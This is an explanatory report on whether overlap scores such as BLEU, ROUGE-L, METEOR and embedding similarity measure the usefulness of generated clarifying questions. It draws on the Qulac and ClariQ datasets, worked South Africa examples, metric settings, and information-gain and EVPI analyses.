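# Scoring clarifying questions by their overlap with human-written reference questions

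## Clarifying questions, their gold references and what makes one useful

A search engine, chatbot or other system asks a clarifying question when a request could mean several things. Language models can now write such questions, and their developers need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. An easy way is to score how much a model's question has in common with one that a person wrote for the same request. The usual scores, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, came out of research on machine translation and summarization and mostly count shared words. Others compare embeddings, which are vectors that a language model produces for words or texts. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. In this report, "overlap score" refers to both kinds. Whether a high overlap score goes with a useful question depends a good deal on how people came to write the questions in the datasets,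 and on what "useful" means.

Wang, Craswell and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Clarifying Question Generation for Conversational Search*, give the example of two people who search for "dinosaur". One wants the Discovery Channel's dinosaur site, which has pictures and games, and the other wants to know what kinds of dinosaurs there are. "Dinosaur" is the query, and each of the two needs is a facet. A system that cannot tell which facet the user means might ask "Would you like to see some pictures?" or "Are you looking for a specific web page?" Either question would probably separate these two users. Suppose the human-written question for this query in a dataset is the one about the web page. That question is the reference, or gold question, and if a system produces the question about pictures, that is the candidate. The candidate and the reference share only the word "you".

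### How people wrote the questions

Both dinosaur questions come from Qulac ("Questions for lack of clarity"), a dataset that Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues released in 2019 with *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*. They took their queries from the 2009 to 2012 Web Track of TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. TREC designed these topics to test whether a search engine can cover several meanings on one results page, so each topic came with a list of facets. Of the 198 topics in Qulac, 57 are ambiguous in the strict sense that the query has distinct interpretations, and the other 141 are only underspecified. Together they have 762 facets, a little under four per topic. Aliannejadi and colleagues treated each facet as the intent of a different user typing the same query.

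The questions came mostly from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers asked each worker to act as a conversational agent such as Microsoft's Cortana, and explained with examples what a facet is. The worker entered the query in a search engine and scanned the first three pages of results. For difficult queries such as "toilet", where the results help little, the worker typed the query followed by a space and read the autocomplete suggestions. The worker then wrote six questions about the facets they had found. Two workers did this for each topic, which gave twelve questions per topic. No worker could do the task more than twice, because the researchers wanted varied language.

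Two expert annotators marked the invalid and duplicate questions, matched the questions to TREC's facets, and added a question wherever a facet needed a more specific one. That left 2,639 questions. Another group of workers then wrote the answers. Each worker saw a topic, one facet and one question, and replied as someone with that information need would, or chose a "No answer" tag if the facet description did not answer the question. This produced 10,277 question-answer pairs.

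Qulac's question writers had to find the facets themselves; the published steps include no list of TREC's facets. The steps also include no request for the single best question, for the one that would divide the possible meanings most evenly, or for phrasing that another writer would also choose. The researchers also wanted the collection to contain "sufficient negative samples", questions that a good selection model should learn to pass over. None of this is a fault in Qulac, which had a different purpose, but it makes the questions an odd choice as reference answers.

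ClariQ, the successor, grew out of ConvAI3, a 2020 competition for dialogue systems. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) extended the topics to TREC's 2009 to 2014 tracks, for a total of 298 topics, 1,070 facets and 3,304 questions. Annotators rewrote the keyword queries as conversational requests ("land surveyor" became "I'm interested to know about land surveyor") and rated how much each one needed clarification on a scale from 1 to 4. Some 48 of the topics have a single meaning, so that a system could also learn when not to ask. The new question writers followed much the same instructions as the earlier ones: look through three pages of results, find the facets and write six questions.

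### From choosing a question to writing one

Neither dataset was originally designed to test generated text. Offline testing needs a stored human answer to every question a system might ask, so Qulac limits the system to a question bank, a fixed pool of all the questions collected for the dataset. The system chooses a question from the bank. The evaluation adds that question and its stored answer for the facet being tested to the query, then runs the document search again. The system's score is the quality of the new ranking for that facet. The wording of a question therefore matters only to the extent that it helps the search, directly or through the answer it prompted.

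ClariQ kept this arrangement, along with the Qulac paper's second check of whether a system can rank a topic's own questions above the rest of the bank. *ConvAI3* (2020), the competition's description by Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, has "Generating Clarifying Questions" in its full title, but in the first stage systems had to return the most suitable question from the bank. The organisers remarked that a second stage with live users would probably require generative models. The winning entry, described in *A Clarifying Question Selection System from NTES_ALONG in Convai3 Challenge* (2020), was a selection system.

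The change came with Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani (2021), in *Towards Facet-Driven Generation of Clarifying Questions for Conversational Search*. They argued that a fixed pool of questions had been a necessary starting point but was unrealistic, because nobody can collect every possible question in advance. They wanted to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to write a question from a query and a facet, so they needed examples containing all three. ClariQ did not link its questions to facets in a form they could use, so they extracted a facet from each question. They removed the opening (ten stock openings, such as "are you interested in", cover about 80% of the questions), kept the verbs, nouns and noun phrases, and deleted any word already in the query. For example, they reduced "are you interested in learning about treatments for von willebrand disease" to "treatments".

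This dataset, ClariQ-FKw (for "facet keywords"), consists of triples of query, facet and question. The training set has 1,756 triples covering 187 queries, with an average of 9.39 questions per query. The evaluation set has 425 triples covering 50 queries, with an average of 8.5. To test a system, researchers give it the query and the facet words and compare its output with the question in the triple. Sekulić and colleagues used BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and an embedding score for the comparison, and also used human judges. Wang and colleagues later tested their generation systems on the same 425 evaluation triples, with the human question as "gold reference".

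| | Qulac | ClariQ | ClariQ-FKw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 198 | 298 | 237 |
| Facets | 762, from TREC | 1,070, from TREC | keywords cut from each question |
| Questions | 2,639 | 3,304 | 2,181, one per triple |
| The system's task | choose from a bank | choose from a bank | write a question |
| Usual automatic score | document ranking, recall of relevant questions | document ranking, recall of relevant questions | overlap with the reference |

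Because the conversion takes the facet words from the reference, a system that repeats its input is sure of some overlap. One training reference reads "are you interested in a desciption of aytypical squamous cells", and its facet words are "aytypical desciption", with both typing errors kept. Some references are also poor questions. In one training triple, the request is about Rocky Mountain News, a newspaper, but the reference question is whether the user wants information about the national park. People wrote eight or nine questions for a typical query, but each triple holds only one, so a candidate is compared with that one alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure only whether a system can ask about the given facet, and that a candidate may score low just because it reflects a different one.

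### Four meanings of "useful"

Most papers on generated questions measure usefulness with a human label. Wang and colleagues had annotators grade each question as good, fair or bad, and defined a question as useful if it fits the user's query, reflects the facet and would help the system find an answer. For the request "Tell me about computer programming" with the facet "courses", the question "are you interested in computer programming" fails because it repeats the request, and a question about courses for children fails because it is too specific. Sekulić and his co-authors instead showed annotators two questions at a time and asked which was more useful. The definition used by Wang and colleagues ties usefulness to the facet the reference came from, so a sensible question about another facet does badly on both the human label and the overlap score, and the two measures agree partly because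 of this set-up.

Information gain needs no judge. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about the user's need once the user has answered:

IG = H(F) − Σₐ P(a) · H(F | a)

Here F is the facet the user has in mind, a runs over the possible answers, P(a) is the probability of answer a, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in bits. With four equally likely facets, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A yes-or-no question that fits two of the four removes 1 bit, and one that fits a single facet removes about 0.81 bits on average. The measure is exact, but it requires the probabilities of the facets and of the answers as inputs. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a variant, counterfactual information gain, to teach language models to clarify.

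Qulac's own standard was the search result, and by that standard usefulness depends on the question and the answer together. *Estimating the Usefulness of Clarifying Questions and Answers for Conversational Search* (Sekulić, Łajewska and colleagues, 2024) labelled 150 exchanges from ClariQ by what each part would add to the query. The answer alone was useful in 53% of cases, the question alone in 11%, both in 6% and neither in 32% (the figures are rounded). In one example, a user who asks about computer programming gets the question "Are you interested in a coding bootcamp?" and replies that no, they want career options for programmers. The question was based on a wrong guess but still led the user to state the need. An annotator who saw only the question and the facet might well have marked it down. Unhelpful exchanges can also make the results worse. On a different dataset, when the paper's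 classifier labelled neither part useful and the system added both to the query anyway, the quality of the top three results was 13% lower than with a system that asked nothing.

Better results do not always make users more satisfied, though, and Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, define useful questions as those that lead to higher satisfaction. The ConvAI3 organisers give an example in which a user asks about Zurich zoo, says no to a question about opening hours, and then exclaims "You are reading my mind!" when the system asks about the number of elephants. The elephant question is relevant, but the conversation has turned into a guessing game, so the organisers planned to have users rate relevance and naturalness separately. According to Rahmani and colleagues, only MIMICS and MIMICS-Duo, two datasets from Microsoft's search engine Bing,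 allow evaluation based on satisfaction, and their labels are again grades of good, fair or bad that people assigned. Qulac and ClariQ, the sources of the gold questions discussed here, have no satisfaction labels.

### Single questions and whole systems

Once a researcher has chosen a meaning of "useful" and collected ratings for it, an overlap score can be compared with those ratings on two levels. Item-level correlation measures whether individual questions with higher scores also get higher ratings. System-level agreement measures whether systems rank in the same order by average score as by average rating. The two can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Systems A and B each write one question for each of four queries, people rate the questions' usefulness from 1 to 5, and a program computes an overlap score between 0 and 1.

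| Query | A: rating | A: overlap | B: rating | B: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 |

On average, A beats B on both overlap score and human rating, so the two measures agree perfectly at the system level. Across the eight individual questions, however, their correlation is only 0.2, and on queries 2 and 3 the question that people liked less has the higher overlap score. A score can also follow the ratings closely from question to question but still rank two similar systems in the wrong order, if something such as a habitual opening phrase consistently raises one system's scores by a small amount.

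When only two systems are compared, agreement on their order is also weak evidence, because chance alone would produce it half the time. In the ClariQ paper, Aliannejadi and colleagues compared two question selectors, built on the language models ELECTRA and RoBERTa, in conversations of several turns, using document ranking instead of overlap as the automatic measure. The ELECTRA selector scored slightly higher on document ranking, and in a human comparison of 120 pairs of dialogues it won 56% of the judgments on which system asked better clarifying questions. They took this agreement as a sign that their automatic evaluation approximates true quality, but it covers only one pair of systems, separated by a narrow margin.

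A developer choosing which of two models to ship can use a score that is noisy on single questions, as long as its averages rank the models correctly. Someone who uses the score to filter individual questions, or as a reward in training, needs it to be accurate for each question.

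## How BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and embedding similarity score a question

A small example from Wang and colleagues is enough to follow the usual overlap scores by hand. The request is "I am looking for information about South Africa" and the facet is pictures. They give a reference and two candidates:

- Reference: "would you like to see some pictures of South Africa"
- Candidate 1: "would you like to take pictures of"
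- Candidate 2: "are you looking for pictures of South Africa"

Candidate 1 is the worse question because it stops mid-sentence and asks about taking pictures instead of seeing them. Wang and colleagues point out that it still shares more words with the reference than candidate 2 does, mostly because of the stock opening "would you like to". They mark the shared words but give no scores, so the example doesn't show whether each formula ranks candidate 1 higher.

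### BLEU

BLEU was developed at IBM to evaluate machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* that they measured quality as closeness to a professional human translation. They wanted a test that runs in seconds and can reuse the same reference translations, because panels of human raters were expensive and changed from one evaluation to the next.

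The usual version, BLEU-4, looks at n-grams of one to four words:

1. For each length n, count how many of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs there, a rule known as clipping. A candidate that reads "pictures pictures pictures" therefore gets credit for one word out of three.
2. Divide that count by the number of n-grams of that length in the candidate. The result is the precision pₙ.
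3. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP. With c words in the candidate and r in the reference, BP is 1 if c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) if the candidate is shorter.

BLEU-4 = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Without the penalty, very short candidates would do too well, since precision takes no account of what a candidate leaves out. The counts for the South Africa questions are:

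| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 6 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| 2-grams shared | 4 of 6 | 3 of 7 |
| 3-grams shared | 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| 4-grams shared | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.489 | 0.366 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.651 | 0.779 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

BLEU-4 scores the worse question slightly higher. Each candidate shares one 4-gram with the reference, "would you like to" for candidate 1 and "pictures of South Africa" for candidate 2, and the formula gives both the same credit. Candidate 1's opening also supplies four of its six shared words and both of its shared 3-grams.

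The length of the n-grams matters too. On French and Spanish newswire translated into English, Papineni and his co-authors found that short n-grams were better at predicting whether a translation had the right content, and long ones at predicting whether it was fluent. Single words predicted content best. A stock opening is already fluent, so matching long n-grams raises a clarifying question's score for fluency that took the system no effort. Candidate 2 still scores lower when only single words are counted (BLEU-1), at 0.49 against 0.56.

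### ROUGE-L

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures for comparing machine-written summaries with ideal ones written by people. Papers on question generation mostly use ROUGE-L. The L stands for longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Lin (2004) illustrates what word order adds with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" share the same n-grams with it, "police" and "the gunman", although in the second sentence the gunman does the killing. The longest common subsequence with the reference is three words for the first sentence ("police the gunman") and two for the second ("the gunman").

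Dividing the length of the subsequence by the candidate's length gives precision, and dividing it by the reference's length gives recall. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, simplifies to

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 · LCS / (c + r)

Candidate 1 shares the six words "would you like to … pictures of" with the reference, so it scores 12/17, or 0.71. Candidate 2 shares five words, "you … pictures of South Africa", and scores 10/18, or 0.56. The worse question again scores higher, by a wider margin than under BLEU-4. Lin's slides use recall alone, which would give 0.60 and 0.50, so comparing two papers' ROUGE-L figures requires knowing which form each paper used.

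### METEOR

METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005), another translation measure, can match a word in the candidate to a word in the reference by surface form, stem or meaning. It therefore matches "picture" to "pictures", which BLEU treats as different words. *QAScore* (Ji, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on scoring generated questions, gives "friend" and "friends" as an example of a stem match and "well" and "good" as a match by meaning. The synonyms come from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words.

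From the matched words METEOR computes precision P and recall R and combines them with a heavy weight on recall. It then subtracts a fragmentation penalty for matches that lie scattered. A chunk is a run of matched words that are next to each other, in the same order, in both texts. With the constants of the 2005 version:

METEOR = [10 · P · R / (R + 9 · P)] · [1 − 0.5 · (chunks / matches)³]

EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, gives a METEOR example that scores "the cat was sat on the mat" against the reference "the cat sat on the mat". All six reference words match, but the extra "was" splits them into two chunks, so the penalty is under 2% and the score is 0.965. When no two matched words are neighbours, the penalty reaches its maximum and halves the score.

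Both South Africa candidates have two chunks. If only exact matches count, candidate 1 scores 0.61 and candidate 2 scores 0.49. Later versions of METEOR made the constants adjustable, so these scores would vary somewhat by version.

A question about the wrong facet can score high, and stock openings are only part of the reason. Wang and colleagues list maps as another facet of the same South Africa request. For a user who wants pictures, "would you like to see some maps of South Africa" is the wrong question, but it differs from the reference in only one of ten words. It scores 0.66 on BLEU-4 and 0.90 on both ROUGE-L and METEOR, far more than candidate 2. The formulas treat "pictures" as one word among ten, although it is the only word that distinguishes this user's need from a need for maps.

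### Borrowing the scores for questions

Researchers applied these formulas to questions well before anyone generated clarifying questions from ClariQ. In *Learning to Ask*, Du, Shao and Cardie (2017) trained a neural network to write reading-comprehension questions from Wikipedia sentences and evaluated it with BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Instead of writing a question, one of their baselines copied the longest piece of the input sentence between punctuation marks. On a scale of 0 to 100, the copied text got a BLEU-4 score of 11.20, compared with 11.18 for a rule-based question writer and 12.28 for the best neural model. ROUGE-L separated copying from the rule-based system more clearly, with scores of 22.47 and 30.98. The BLEU result is still relevant despite the age of the systems, because it concerns the formula, which papers still use.

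Ji and colleagues have an example of the same kind as Wang's. The reference is "What is the address of DCU?" (Dublin City University). The fragment "address of DCU" is clumsy but anyone could answer it, and "What is the address of" leaves out the one thing that matters. The scores go the other way:

| | "address of DCU" | "What is the address of" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 36.8 | 81.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 66.7 | 90.9 |
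| METEOR | 38.0 | 41.4 |

Every word of "address of DCU" occurs in the reference, so its BLEU-1 precision is perfect and only the brevity penalty lowers its score.

One remedy is to give words different weights. Nema and Khapra's Answerability score (2018), which Ji and colleagues describe, sorts the words of a question into four types: content words, named entities, question words such as "what", and function words such as "of". It computes precision and recall for each type, takes a weighted sum of each across the types, and combines the two sums into an F1 score. Researchers often use a weighted average of Answerability and BLEU, called Q-BLEU. In the South Africa example, heavier weights for content words and names would help candidate 2, because it includes "South Africa" and candidate 1 doesn't. They would do less to correct the score of the maps question, which gets the name right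 and misses only one content word.

### Scoring only the question body

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, designed for clarifying questions. They remove the stock opening from both candidate and reference and score only the question body. They did this partly because of the South Africa example and partly because their own systems received the openings as prompts, so a score on the full question would give a model credit for words the researchers supplied. For one of their baselines, which had little help besides the openings, the change cut BLEU-4 from 9.96 to 3.21.

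In the example, the reference body is "see some pictures of South Africa", candidate 1's body is "take pictures of", and candidate 2's body is "pictures of South Africa". Every n-gram in candidate 2's body occurs in the reference, so its four precisions are all 1, and only the brevity penalty (four words against six) lowers the score. Candidate 1's body has three words, so it contains no 4-gram, and its one 3-gram has no match in the reference, so its BLEU-4 is 0.

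| | BLEU-4, full | ROUGE-L, full | METEOR, full | BLEU-4, body | ROUGE-L, body | METEOR, body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Maps question | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

All three body scores now put candidate 2 above candidate 1, as a person would. The maps question still scores higher than candidate 2 on ROUGE-L and METEOR, because it matches the reference on "see some … of South Africa" and candidate 2 has no "see some". BLEU-4 gives the maps question 0 only because the word "maps" is in the middle of the body and breaks every possible 4-gram. If the reference had been longer, with four shared words in a row on one side of "maps", the score would have been well above zero.

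The method also needs a rule for where an opening ends. About a fifth of ClariQ's questions use none of the ten stock openings, so they have no obvious place to cut. Even a clear cut can treat the verb inconsistently. "Are you looking for" includes the verb, while "would you like to" leaves the verb "see" in the body, which is part of why candidate 2 loses points for being short.

### Comparing embeddings

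Word matching can also score good paraphrases too low. "Do you want to look at photographs of South Africa" means the same as the reference, but the longest run of words they share is "of South Africa". They have no 4-gram in common, so the paraphrase's BLEU-4 is 0. METEOR counts "you" and "to" as matches and can pair "photographs" with "pictures" through WordNet, but it matches single words, so it can't recognize that "do you want to" as a whole means the same as "would you like to". Embedding scores are meant to capture this kind of equivalence.

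BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 for generated text in general, compares the two questions token by token (a token is a word or part of one). BERT, a language model from Google, reads each question and produces a vector for every token that depends on the words around it. Each candidate token then looks for its closest partner in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. Doing the same from the reference's side gives the recall. As Ji and colleagues set it out, with q₁ to qₘ for the candidate's token vectors and r₁ to rₙ for the reference's:

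P = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · rⱼ)

R = (1/n) · Σⱼ maxᵢ (qᵢ · rⱼ)

BERTScore = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

If the vectors have length 1, the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Photographs" and "pictures" have similar vectors, so the paraphrase no longer lowers the score much.

But "maps" and "pictures" are also fairly similar, since both are things people look at and they appear between the same words in these two questions. Averaging makes this worse. If the nine words that the maps question shares with the reference count as perfect matches, and x is the similarity of "maps" and "pictures", then BERTScore is (9 + x)/10, which is 0.9 even if x is zero. In practice the nine matches are slightly less than perfect, because each vector depends on its context, but a single decisive word still can't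 lower the average much.

A sentence embedding is simpler still. The model turns each whole question into one vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| · |v|)

Embedding similarity doesn't show which words matched. Developers usually train embedding models for search, where texts on the same topic should lie close together. Two questions about South Africa are on the same topic even if they ask about different facets.

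This kind of score is in current use. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, a paper from August, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to decide when to ask a clarifying question and what to ask. One of their measures of question quality is "clarifying question semantic similarity", or CQSS. They embed the generated question and the reference with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, take the cosine, and average over all N questions:

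CQSS = (1/N) · Σᵢ cos(e(candidateᵢ), e(referenceᵢ))

They applied CQSS to 15 systems on three test sets. Some results support the score. Their training method picks the questions that most reduce disagreement among several models' answers, and when they left out that selection step, CQSS fell on all three sets, from 0.67 to 0.52 in the largest case. Other results raise doubts about the score. On CLAMBER, a benchmark of ambiguous requests, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.64 and Yang's multi-model pipeline, CLAIM-Agent, scored 0.60, although a language-model judge found that Llama asked about the right missing information only 33% of the time and CLAIM-Agent 58%.

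That comparison is imperfect because each system is scored only on the requests where it chose to ask, so the two averages cover different requests. It is still consistent with the worry about maps and pictures. All 15 systems score between 0.59 and 0.67 on CLAMBER, and a system can evidently reach the middle of that range while asking mostly about the wrong thing. A difference of a few hundredths in CQSS is hard to interpret without another measure.

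### Settings that change the number

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, complained that people talk about "the" BLEU score when BLEU is a formula with several settings, which papers often fail to report. On the usual scale of 0 to 100 he found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations. The South Africa example shows how much these settings can matter for texts as short as clarifying questions. Each row of this table changes only what it names:

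| BLEU-4 computed on | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| full questions, no punctuation | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| the same, with add-one smoothing | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| full questions, "?" attached to the last word | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| full questions, "?" as a separate token | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| question bodies, no smoothing | 0 | 0.61 |
| question bodies, with add-one smoothing | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| full questions, with a second reference | 0.42 | 0.69 |

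**Smoothing.** BLEU multiplies its four precisions, so one zero makes the whole score zero. This happens often with single sentences but rarely with whole documents. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven ways of replacing the zeros. The one in the table adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every n-gram length above one. Candidate 1's three-word body contains no 4-grams, so "0 of 0" becomes "1 of 1", which oddly gives it a perfect 4-gram precision.

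On translations into English, all seven smoothing methods brought sentence scores closer to human judgment. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, rose from 0.165 without smoothing to between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. The ranking of whole systems hardly changed. Smoothing therefore matters mainly for scoring or filtering single questions, and the default settings of common tools differ. NLTK's *BLEU Score*, a function in a widely used Python library, applies no smoothing unless the user asks for it. *mteval v13a*, a script from the American standards institute NIST, smooths sentence scores by default.

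A program has to split text into tokens before it can count words, and how it treats punctuation can change the scores. Wang and colleagues print their example without question marks. If all three questions end in a question mark and the program treats it as a separate token, candidate 2 gains a match at every n-gram length, because the question mark extends the run of words it shares with the reference, which now ends in "South Africa ?". Candidate 1 gains only a single-token match. Candidate 2 then overtakes it on BLEU-4, by 0.37 to 0.29, though ROUGE-L and METEOR still favour candidate 1, by 0.74 to 0.60 and 0.63 to 0.55. BLEU therefore ranks this pair wrongly when the text is scored as printed, but correctly after this common change in preprocessing.

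Post said the variation he found came mainly from differences in how researchers tokenise and normalise the reference. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that normalising punctuation and then tokenising aggressively could raise BLEU by several points without changing the translations. Sign-language research provides an extreme example, where the output consists of labels such as "HAMBURG1*". In *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022), one output scores 25.61 with the default tokeniser, which splits off the asterisks so that they count as matching words, and 10.18 without it. The 10.18 also depends on smoothing, because that output shares no run of three labels with its reference.

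Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a tool that does its own tokenising and doesn't let the user preprocess the reference. It also prints a "signature" listing the settings, and two scores are comparable if their signatures are identical. The 2021 review found that papers often left the signature out.

Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole test sets. Their method adds up the matches over all the sentences, divides by the total number of n-grams, and computes one brevity penalty from the total lengths. Many people instead score each sentence and average the results. Suppose a system had produced the bodies of candidates 1 and 2 for two requests with the same reference. Averaging their scores of 0 and 0.61 gives 0.30. Pooling the counts first gives 0.40, because candidate 1's other matches now count even though it has no matching 4-gram. CLAIM's cosine is a plain average, so the issue does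 not come up there.

BLEU can use more than one reference. An n-gram counts as a match if any reference contains it, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the candidate. METEOR scores the candidate against each reference separately and keeps the best result, according to WordDisk, another online encyclopedia. The last row of the table adds an invented second reference, "are you looking for photos of South Africa". Candidate 1 has the same n-gram matches as before, and its score rises only because the new reference is shorter. Candidate 2's score rises from 0.28 to 0.69, mostly because the new reference happens to open with the same words.

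## Why many different questions can resolve the same ambiguity

Adding a second reference question about pictures barely raises the overlap score of a question about South Africa's population, although that question might serve the user just as well. To compare questions about different facets, it helps to ignore their wording and look at what information the possible answers would give the system.

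According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, the partition semantics of Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) treats the meaning of a question as the set of its complete answers, which exclude each other and together cover every possibility. A clarifying question therefore divides the user's possible needs into groups, one for each answer. Two questions that produce the same groups resolve the same ambiguity, however different their wording.

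### Counting the gain in bits

Entropy, the measure of uncertainty in the formula for information gain, is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of need i. Suppose that people who ask about South Africa want pictures, a map, the population or travel advice, each with probability 1/4. Then H is 2 bits.

A yes-or-no question about one of the four equally likely needs, such as pictures, gains 0.81 bits on average. The user answers "yes" a quarter of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. A "no" leaves three needs, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is therefore 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 of the original 2 bits. A question about two of the needs gains 1 bit, and an open question gains all 2 bits if the user answers it fully.

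There are seven ways to divide four needs into two groups. Four of them separate one need from the other three, and three make two pairs. For k needs, the number of ways is 2^(k−1) − 1. Each division can be worded in many ways. The table compares five questions with the reference "would you like to see some pictures of South Africa". The comparison uses full questions, with punctuation removed and no smoothing.

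| Question | Gain in bits | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| a copy of the reference | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| would you like to see some maps of South Africa | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| would you like to know the population of South Africa | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| would you like to see pictures or a map of South Africa | 1 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| what would you like to know about South Africa | 2 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

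The copy gets a perfect score, but its gain is the lowest possible for a question that separates any of these four needs from the others. The open question has the highest gain and the lowest scores in the table.

The fourth question shows that the same wording can have different gains. In the table it is treated as a yes-or-no question, but a user could also take it as a choice and reply "a map". Similarly, "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, can be answered with "yes" or with a country. If the fourth question is taken as a choice, there are three groups (pictures, map, neither) and the gain is 1.5 bits, but the overlap score stays the same.

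Aliannejadi and colleagues, who created Qulac, would probably accept most of this. One reason they gave for building on TREC's topics was that a question about any of a topic's facets provides high information gain. If so, a typical Qulac query, which has about four facets, has several good clarifying questions, and a single reference includes only one of them.

Developers can also estimate a question's information gain without a list of needs. For CLAIM, Yang and colleagues have several language models answer the user's request, group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. They then add a candidate question and a simulated user's reply, collect new answers and compute the entropy again. The question with the largest drop in entropy, and so the highest information gain, goes into the training data. However, they later score the trained model's questions by their similarity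 to a reference.

### Questions that guess wrong

The calculation for the pictures question assumed that a user who doesn't want pictures says "no" and nothing else, but many people say more. In Wang and colleagues' table of the 17 most common four-word openings of answers to clarifying questions, 11 begin with "no", as in "no I am looking" and "no I need information". Someone who replies "no, I am looking for the population" has removed all the uncertainty, even though the question was about the wrong facet.

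In *Analysing the Effect of Clarifying Questions on Document Ranking in Conversational Search*, Krasakis, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2020) sorted 8,132 Qulac answers by whether they contained "yes" or "no" and whether they were longer than one word. They found "no" in 54% of the answers and "yes" in 20%. Of the answers with "no", 87% had more than one word.

They also measured how the exchange affected a simple word-matching search engine. Adding the question and a longer "no" to the query improved the quality of the top 20 results by 20.5% compared with the query alone. A longer "yes" improved it by 16%. A bare "no" lowered it by 18.5%, because the search now included words from a question about something else. These percentages make wrong guesses look slightly better than they were, since those searches started from worse results and still ended below the ones with a longer "yes". A modern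 search engine might also handle a bare "no" better. Still, a wrong guess clearly improved the results when the user explained what they wanted instead.

If 87% of the users who say "no" also name their need, the pictures question yields 1.84 bits on average instead of 0.81. In the same data, 78% of the "yes" answers were longer than one word, and if those also name the need, the pictures-or-map question improves to 1.82 bits. These assumptions are generous, because a longer answer may still be vague, and the crowd workers who wrote the answers had a description of the need in front of them. Still, the results weaken the complaint that references about a single need are poor questions. The choice of facet also matters less under these assumptions, because the pictures question and the population question both yield 1.84 bits, yet an overlap score separates them as sharply as before.

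### Valuing a question by its likely answers

Information gain counts every reduction in uncertainty equally, whether or not it helps. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, started from the help instead. They used a measure from decision theory, the expected value of perfect information, on posts from technical forums:

EVPI(q | p) = Σₐ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a)

Here p is the post, q is the question, and a is a possible answer. U(p + a) is how complete the post would be with that answer added. A question's value is the average usefulness of its possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

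In their example, someone asks for help with environment variables on the operating system Ubuntu, and a reader could ask:

- What version of Ubuntu do you have?
- What is the make of your wifi card?
- Is your system Ubuntu 14.10 with one exact version of the kernel, on a 64-bit processor?

The wifi question is easy to answer, but the answer won't help. A "yes" to the third question would help a great deal but is unlikely, and a "no" would give almost no information. To use invented numbers, if 90% of people can state their version and the answer is worth 0.8, the first question is worth 0.72. If the third question has a 2% chance of a "yes" worth 1 and a 98% chance of a "no" worth 0.05, it is worth about 0.07.

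In 2018, Rao and Daumé ranked ten candidate questions for each post, using one neural network to predict answers and another to judge their usefulness. For 27.7% of posts, at least one of two experts had picked the top-ranked question as best, compared with 25.2% for a network that had the same information but did not compute an expected value. When they removed the question people had originally asked from the candidates, the neural systems no longer differed significantly, so the results support their model only modestly. The experts' labels are more informative about reference questions. For about 85% of posts, both experts accepted more than two of the ten candidates as valid, and for half of the posts more than three, though they seldom agreed on which was best.

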